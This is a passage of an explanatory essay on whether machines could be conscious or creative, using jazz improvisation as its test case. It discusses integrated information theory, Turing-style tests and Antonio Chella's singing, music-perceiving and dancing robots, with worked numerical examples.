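Chella and Manzotti admit that ordinary engineering works against integration. Engineers divide a hard problem into easier ones and build a module for each, with little information passing between modules. An improvising program might have one module that finds the beat, another that names the chord and a third that picks the notes. The third needs to receive only "bar five, F seventh", and the engineer can repair or replace the others without touching it. This separation makes the program manageable but keeps its integration low. Chella and Manzotti say the theory requires "maximum interaction" between subsystems,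 but the subsystems must also keep some independence. If they all always changed together, the system would have very few states and would lose its differentiation.

Koch and Tononi proposed their own Turing test, in which an examiner shows a machine a picture and asks for a short description. Their example is a film still in which one man points a gun and another raises his hands in front of shelves of bottles. A conscious machine should gather that this is a robbery in a liquor store, and should describe any other scene as well as a person would. In 2008 they wrote that no machine came close. Today's AI models, running on conventional chips, can describe a still like this one as a liquor store robbery.

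The test is in tension with the theory, because Φ depends on how the parts of a physical system act on one another, while the test measures only what the system produces. Two machines can produce the same descriptions, or the same solo, with very different causal structures. Tononi and Koch themselves concluded in 2015 that a digital computer would experience next to nothing even if its behaviour were equivalent to ours. On their theory, a program on an ordinary computer could improvise flawlessly without consciously hearing a note. To find out whether an improviser was conscious, we would have to examine its hardware rather than its solo.

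The theory also undermines three of Chella and Manzotti's other conditions. Koch and Tononi argue that consciousness does not require emotion, sensing the world or acting in it. Patients with locked-in syndrome are almost completely paralysed but fully conscious. Some people with damage to the front of the brain have little emotion, even about their own condition, but still see and hear much as others do. If Koch and Tononi are right, a machine could be conscious without a responsive body, a band or emotions, even if it needs all three to improvise well.

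Chella and Manzotti noted in 2012 that the theory had provoked heated debate, and it still does. In 2023 more than a hundred researchers signed an open letter calling it pseudoscience, arguing that experiments had not tested the theory as a whole. Someone who rejects the theory can also reject its conclusion about computers, but the 2012 paper offers no other account of experience in machines.

### Playing as evidence of experience

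Paul Schweizer argued, without relying on integrated information, that a robot's behaviour leaves open whether it has experiences. In *Could There be a Turing Test for Qualia?* (2012), he imagined a robot that could do everything people can do, both in conversation and in the physical world. Such a robot would need what the philosopher Ned Block calls access consciousness, meaning that information is available to guide its speech, reasoning and action. For example, if someone warns it about a banana peel, it must register the peel and step over it. But it would not obviously need phenomenal consciousness, Block's term for felt experience.

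Schweizer then made the test harder. An examiner would question the robot at endless length about its experiences while they both listened to the same concertos by Vivaldi and Schubert, or drank the same wine. He thought that passing would be extremely powerful evidence of experience, as good as the evidence we get from other people's behaviour. But access consciousness could in principle explain everything the robot said and did, and felt experience might depend on what the robot was made of.

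A jazz solo is much weaker evidence than that, because the soloist never has to describe the music or explain a choice. Noticing that the drummer has doubled the beat and responding in time requires access consciousness at most. Schweizer also pointed out that a conscious robot might fail his test because its experiences were unlike ours. A conscious machine might also fail the jazz test, since it could hear music vividly and still play it badly, as many people do.

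In *Taking Turing Seriously (But Not Literally)* (2012), William York and Jerry Swan worried about what designers do when the goal is to fool a judge. They observed that programs entered for the Loebner Prize made deliberate typing errors and changed the subject at convenient moments, and they compared this to art forgery. A forger can paint a convincing Matisse without the artistic vision that led Matisse to paint as he did. An improvising program could likewise add breath noises and an occasional fluffed note, which would help it pass without making it a better musician.

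Human players can also distort the result. *The Theater Stage as Laboratory* (2025), a review of AI in live comedy, describes a troupe that asked audiences to identify which performer was getting lines from a chatbot. The other performers confused the audience by learning to sound like an AI. A bassist in the jazz gig problem could confuse listeners in the same way by playing stiffly.

York and Swan preferred a test without deception, in which the judge knows it is a program, works with it for as long as necessary, and assesses how it handles a range of problems. In their paper for the same symposium, Linson and his colleagues also gave up the aim of passing for human. They designed Odessa only to seem to act with a purpose, which they distinguished from seeming human. They accepted Chella and Manzotti's point that an unconscious agent misses part of what improvising is, but they built a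 fairly good partner for free improvisation without trying to make it conscious.

The best reply in defence of the jazz test comes from Turing. We cannot feel what other people feel, so we go by their behaviour and politely assume that everybody is conscious. Turing argued that it is a double standard not to assume the same of a machine that behaves in the same way. On this view, someone who hears grief in a saxophonist's solo and believes it is real should also believe it is real when a machine plays the same solo.

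A solo is rarely what convinces us that a saxophonist is conscious. We would think the person was conscious even if they played badly or had never learned to play. As Schweizer says, we also rely on how people perceive things, move around and respond to their surroundings. We know, too, that they have brains like ours. A machine that passes the jazz test may have nothing in common with us except the playing.

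How the machine learned to play also matters. Passing is evidence of experience only if a conscious machine would be more likely to pass than an unconscious one. A program trained on thousands of human solos might sound human because it has picked up the patterns in them, and we would expect that whether or not it felt anything. A machine that played with expression without ever having heard a human musician would be harder to explain this way. But it would hardly pass for an expert in jazz, because musicians learn jazz largely by listening to one another.

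## Chella's robots that perceive and perform music

### The plan for a singing robot

Four weeks after the Birmingham symposium, Chella, Dindo and three colleagues proposed a robot that would learn to sing improvised jazz duets with a human singer, in *Sing with the Telenoid* (2012). The Telenoid is a child-sized robot from the laboratory of Hiroshi Ishiguro, a Japanese roboticist who co-wrote the paper. A person operates it remotely, and its plain features could belong to anybody, so users can feel as if someone far away were close to them. It has nine motors, according to *Telenoid R1 bot meant to be 'minimalistic human'* (2012), compared with fifty in an android that Ishiguro built to look like himself.

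The project had two phases. In the learning phase, a human operator would control the robot, and in the working phase it would become more and more autonomous. According to the New Scientist report reprinted by All About Jazz, the Telenoid would first copy a singer's movements and simple sounds, and learn to associate parts of the music with emotional states. Chella then wanted to see whether it could use these associations to choose sounds and movements that complemented its partner's.

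Chella and his colleagues planned to have the robot learn using pairs of internal models. Each pair has an inverse model, which works out the command that would produce a desired result, such as a nod, and a forward model, which predicts the result of a command. In a typical system of this kind, the robot has many pairs, each for a different phrase or gesture. While a singer performs, every pair predicts what will come next, and the pair with the smallest error becomes the most active. The robot can then store the performance as a sequence of its most active pairs, such as pair 3, pair 7 and pair 3 again, and later reproduce it with its own voice and body.

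This sounds much like the mental library of phrases that jazz musicians had described to Chella, and reordering stored phrases is again only syntactic creativity. The plan does better on two of the other conditions from 2012. Forward models let a robot use bodily feedback by comparing what it predicted with what it senses, and a duet requires a continuous exchange with another musician. The plan handles emotion only through learned associations, which a robot could use to convey sadness without feeling any.

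The researchers said their goal was to study how people communicate through gesture and prosody (the melody and rhythm of speech). They listed possible applications, none of which requires a conscious robot: a musical game like Guitar Hero, music teaching, the analysis of autism and companion robots for elderly people.

No published account seems to describe the Telenoid singing a duet, with or without an operator. PreScouter's *Japanese Robot Is Currently Being Trained In Italy To Sing* (2012) says that the robot had already learned to mimic people and to sing. But the article opens by saying that researchers were still training it, and it refers readers to New Scientist, which described the singing as a plan.

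Two years later the Telenoid still depended on its operator. For *Telenoid android robot as an embodied perceptual social regulation medium*, Sorbello, Chella and colleagues (2014) had 142 students in Palermo try out the robot with tasks such as booking a hotel room or registering for an exam. The researchers left even partial autonomy to future work, yet concluded that people perceived the robot as "an autonomous cooperative agent". An audience might also have mistaken the robot for autonomous in a jazz duet during the learning phase, when the operator would have made any musical judgements for it.

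### Representing sounds as points

A machine that improvises with others also has to make sense of what they play. Chella worked on this problem in a paper for a workshop in Turin in December 2013 and in a later chapter, *A cognitive architecture for music perception exploiting conceptual spaces* (2015). He extended an architecture he had developed for computer vision, which has three levels. The subconceptual level processes raw sensor data, and the linguistic level uses symbols, such as the name of a chord. Between the two, the conceptual level represents what the system has heard as points in a geometric space.

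Chella took the idea of a conceptual space from the cognitive scientist Peter Gärdenfors. As Lieto, Chella and Frixione explain in *Conceptual Spaces for Cognitive Architectures*, each dimension of the space stands for a quality, such as pitch, brightness or weight. A point represents an individual thing, a region represents a concept, and the distance between two points shows how different the things are. A concept's most typical examples are near the centre of its region. A zebra with polka dots is near the edge of both the region for zebras and the region for dotted things, but near the centre of their overlap.

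For music, Chella built a space of tones and intervals using a measure of dissonance, the roughness we hear when notes clash. An A sounds smooth with the E above it but clashes with the B flat next to it on the keyboard. If distance in the space follows dissonance, A is closer to E than to B flat. The 2013 version covered notes and chords. Lieto and Cruciani (2013), in *Proceedings of AIC 2013*, mention that Chella also outlined a focus of attention that scans the space. A machine in a band might use something like this to follow the bass for a moment and then return to the soloist.

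In *Creativity in Conceptual Spaces*, Chella, Gaglio and colleagues represent a sound as a point in a space of n dimensions. They model the ear as a set of filters tuned to frequencies between 20 and 20,000 hertz (vibrations per second). Fourier analysis splits the sound into simple vibrations, called partials, and gives a coefficient for the strength of each. The list of coefficients, (c₁, c₂, …, cₙ), is a vector that gives the point's position. They call the point a knoxel, by analogy with a pixel.

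Suppose there are only four filters, at 440, 660, 880 and 1,320 hertz. An A at 440 hertz might produce the knoxel (10, 0, 5, 2). The 10 is the strength of the fundamental, the partial that roughly determines the pitch, and the 5 and the 2 are the strengths of higher partials. If a musician plays the same note with every partial twice as strong, the knoxel moves to (20, 0, 10, 4). Another instrument playing the A might produce (10, 0, 1, 6), because the balance of the higher partials helps give an instrument its timbre, or characteristic sound. The knoxel's position depends on pitch, loudness and timbre.

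A chord is a set of knoxels, one for each tone. Chella and his colleagues compare this to their work on vision, where the system represents a hammer as two simple solids, one for the handle and one for the head. Each solid is a knoxel, with eleven numbers for its size, roundness, position and orientation. Just as we recognise a hammer by how its parts fit together, we tell a major chord from a minor one by the relationships between its notes.

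But a microphone does not receive the notes of a chord separately. If an E at 660 hertz has the knoxel (0, 10, 0, 5) and sounds together with the first A, the filters will register something like (10, 10, 5, 7). Both notes contribute to the 7, and the system has to work out that 2 belongs to the A and 5 to the E. Chella and his colleagues do not explain how it would do this. A machine that plays in a band has to separate the sound of the saxophone from that of the piano before it can respond to either.

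Distance in this space is also a poor measure of how similar two pitches sound. A pure tone has only one partial, so with these filters, equally strong pure tones at 440, 660 and 880 hertz would be (10, 0, 0, 0), (0, 10, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 10, 0). Each vector is the same distance from the other two, about 14.1, but we hear the tones at 440 and 880 hertz, which are an octave apart, as the same note at different heights.

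### From a sound to an imagined shape

Chella and his colleagues represent the similarity between octaves when they turn sounds into pictures. Their example is an artificial agent that hears a tone and "imagines" a sphere. The pitch determines where the sphere is and the loudness determines its size. Following the psychologist Roger Shepard, they place the pitches along a helix, a line that winds upwards like a spiral staircase:

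x = r cos(2πω)
y = r sin(2πω)
z = cω

Here r is the radius of the helix and c is the height of one turn. The paper also uses r for the radius of the sphere, but the two radii must be separate, because otherwise a louder note would also widen the helix. If s is the radius of the sphere and L is the loudness, then s = kL, where k is a scaling constant.

The paper calls ω the frequency, but the equations do not work if ω is a number of hertz. The helix would then make a full turn for every hertz, and tones at 440 and 441 hertz would line up as if they were an octave apart. To get one turn per octave, as the researchers intend, ω must be the base-2 logarithm of the frequency relative to a reference. If the reference is 440 hertz, then ω = log₂(f/440), where f is the frequency in hertz. With r and c both set to 1, three tones have these positions:

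| Frequency | ω | Angle | x | y | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 440 Hz | 0 | 0° | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 660 Hz | 0.585 | 211° | −0.86 | −0.51 | 0.585 |
| 880 Hz | 1 | 360° | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The A at 880 hertz is directly above the A at 440, at a distance of 1. The E at 660 hertz is on the far side of the helix, about 2.02 from the lower A. If all three tones sound together and the top one is twice as loud as the others, the agent imagines three spheres, the top one with twice the radius. If the musicians move the whole chord up a semitone, the spheres rise and turn together without changing their pattern, so the helix preserves the relationships that make a chord recognisable in any key.

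It does not show which notes go well together. The B flat that clashes with the lower A is only about 0.52 away from it, much closer than the E that sounds smooth with it. Chella's space of dissonances would be more helpful to an improviser choosing a note to fit a chord.

The researchers present the mapping as a model of analogy, which they consider central to creativity. They mention an old view that ties creativity to skill and language. On this view, an ant that happened to trace a page of Bach's *St Matthew Passion* in the sand would not be creative. The 2012 paper has a similar example, in which the wind plays Verdi. The researchers hoped to show that at least one part of creativity, analogy, can work below the level of language. But they chose the mapping by hand, so a given tone always produces the same sphere, although they say a machine could learn a mapping. The image may be new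 to the agent, but its designers decided in advance what every sound would look like. Chella and Manzotti had made a similar criticism of the robot Kismet.

The paper does not claim that the agent has an inner picture, though the word "imagines" may suggest one. For Gärdenfors, a conceptual space of colours should represent colours as they appear to us. Chella and his colleagues deliberately depart from this by replacing "perception" with "measurement", because they are modelling an artificial agent with sensors. They say that this is justified whatever one thinks about perception. The 2012 paper raised the question of how a machine could hear a saxophone and not merely process sound waves. The later work gives a machine a way to organise the results of its processing, but does not address that question.

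### The dancing robot

Chella also worked on a robot that danced in front of audiences. In *Towards a Cognitive Humanoid Dancer* (2014), Augello, Chella and colleagues outlined a robot that would improvise dances from a repertoire of movements and evaluate the results. Augello, Infantino and colleagues described a working version on NAO, a small humanoid robot, in *Creation and cognition for humanoid live dancing* (2016). It could react to human dancers, and its public performances received "positive feedbacks from the audience".

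Some of Chella's co-authors gave the technical details in a paper he did not co-write, *Exploiting Interactive Genetic Algorithms for Creative Humanoid Dancing* (Manfré, Augello and colleagues, 2016). The robot finds the beats in a piece of music and sorts the sound between them into nine classes of loudness. It then uses a hidden Markov model to choose one of 20 movements for each beat. Such a model treats a series of observations as the product of hidden states that follow one another with certain probabilities. Here the observations are the loudness classes and the hidden states are the movements. The researchers admit that this reverses cause and effect, as if the dance produced the music, but they found it useful.

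Two tables of probabilities control the choice. The transition matrix, which a choreographer designed, gives the probability that one movement follows another. The emission matrix gives the probability of each loudness class for each movement. Suppose the robot can only sway or jump, and is equally likely to start with either:

- Swaying goes with soft music 80% of the time and loud music 20%. Jumping goes with soft music 30% of the time and loud music 70%.
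- After a sway, the robot sways again with probability 0.6 and jumps with probability 0.4. After a jump, it sways with probability 0.9 and jumps again with probability 0.1.

If the music is soft, loud, loud, the best dance is sway, jump, sway. Its score, leaving out the equal starting probabilities, is 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.2, or about 0.040. Sway, jump, jump fits the loudness better but scores only about 0.016, because the robot rarely jumps twice in a row.

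The researchers obtained the emission matrices with a genetic algorithm, which imitates natural selection. They started with 1,000 random matrices and scored each by the dancing it produced for a 73-beat medley. In each generation, the algorithm selected 100 matrices and combined their rows to make new ones. A human teacher also watched simulations of five dances picked at random and could save any of them, even low-scoring ones. The robot's repertoire was complete once the teacher had saved 100 dances.

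The researchers tried four ways of scoring the dances. Three rewarded similarity to a professional's example. The fourth used no example and rewarded correlation between the movements and the loudness of the music. The researchers suggested that this method might be the more creative one. However, to calculate the correlation they had to number the movements from 1 to 20, with similar movements next to each other. The score therefore favoured high-numbered movements in loud passages, so what the robot learned depended partly on how the choreographer had ordered them.

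The dancing robot is more plausibly embodied than the agent that imagines spheres, because what happened to its body changed what it did next. When a quick series of movements made it fall, the system lowered the probability of that combination or removed it. The robot also had simple drives, such as a need to charge its batteries and a need for company, which it satisfied by detecting a human face. Such variables can influence behaviour much as emotions do, but the researchers give no reason to think the robot felt lonely when it saw no face.

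The robot's timing was much less like a jazz musician's. In the version Manfré and colleagues describe, it had to process a whole audio file before dancing to it. When it later recognised the piece, it retrieved the stored analysis and joined in at the right point. The program could therefore take the end of a piece into account when choosing the first movement, whereas a jazz soloist has to start without knowing what the drummer will do eight bars later. The robot's reactions to human dancers were closer to the exchange that Chella and Manzotti had in mind.

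The positive feedback suggests that people enjoyed the performances, but they might have enjoyed any small robot dancing in time. To find out whether the learning mattered, the researchers could have shown some audiences the trained robot and others the same robot making random movements on the beat. Manfré and colleagues report how the scores changed over 50 generations but give no audience ratings. Even a clear preference for the trained robot would be evidence only about the quality of the dance.

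Chella later turned to robots that talk to themselves. The Italian news agency ANSA (2021) reported that he and Arianna Pipitone had programmed Pepper, another humanoid robot, to think out loud. His 2026 book, *Può un robot emozionarsi?* ("Can a robot feel emotion?"), describes a model that links this inner speech to artificial emotions. In his review of the book, Manzotti praised the engineering but argued that the robot's words become a dialogue only when someone outside the robot interprets them as one.
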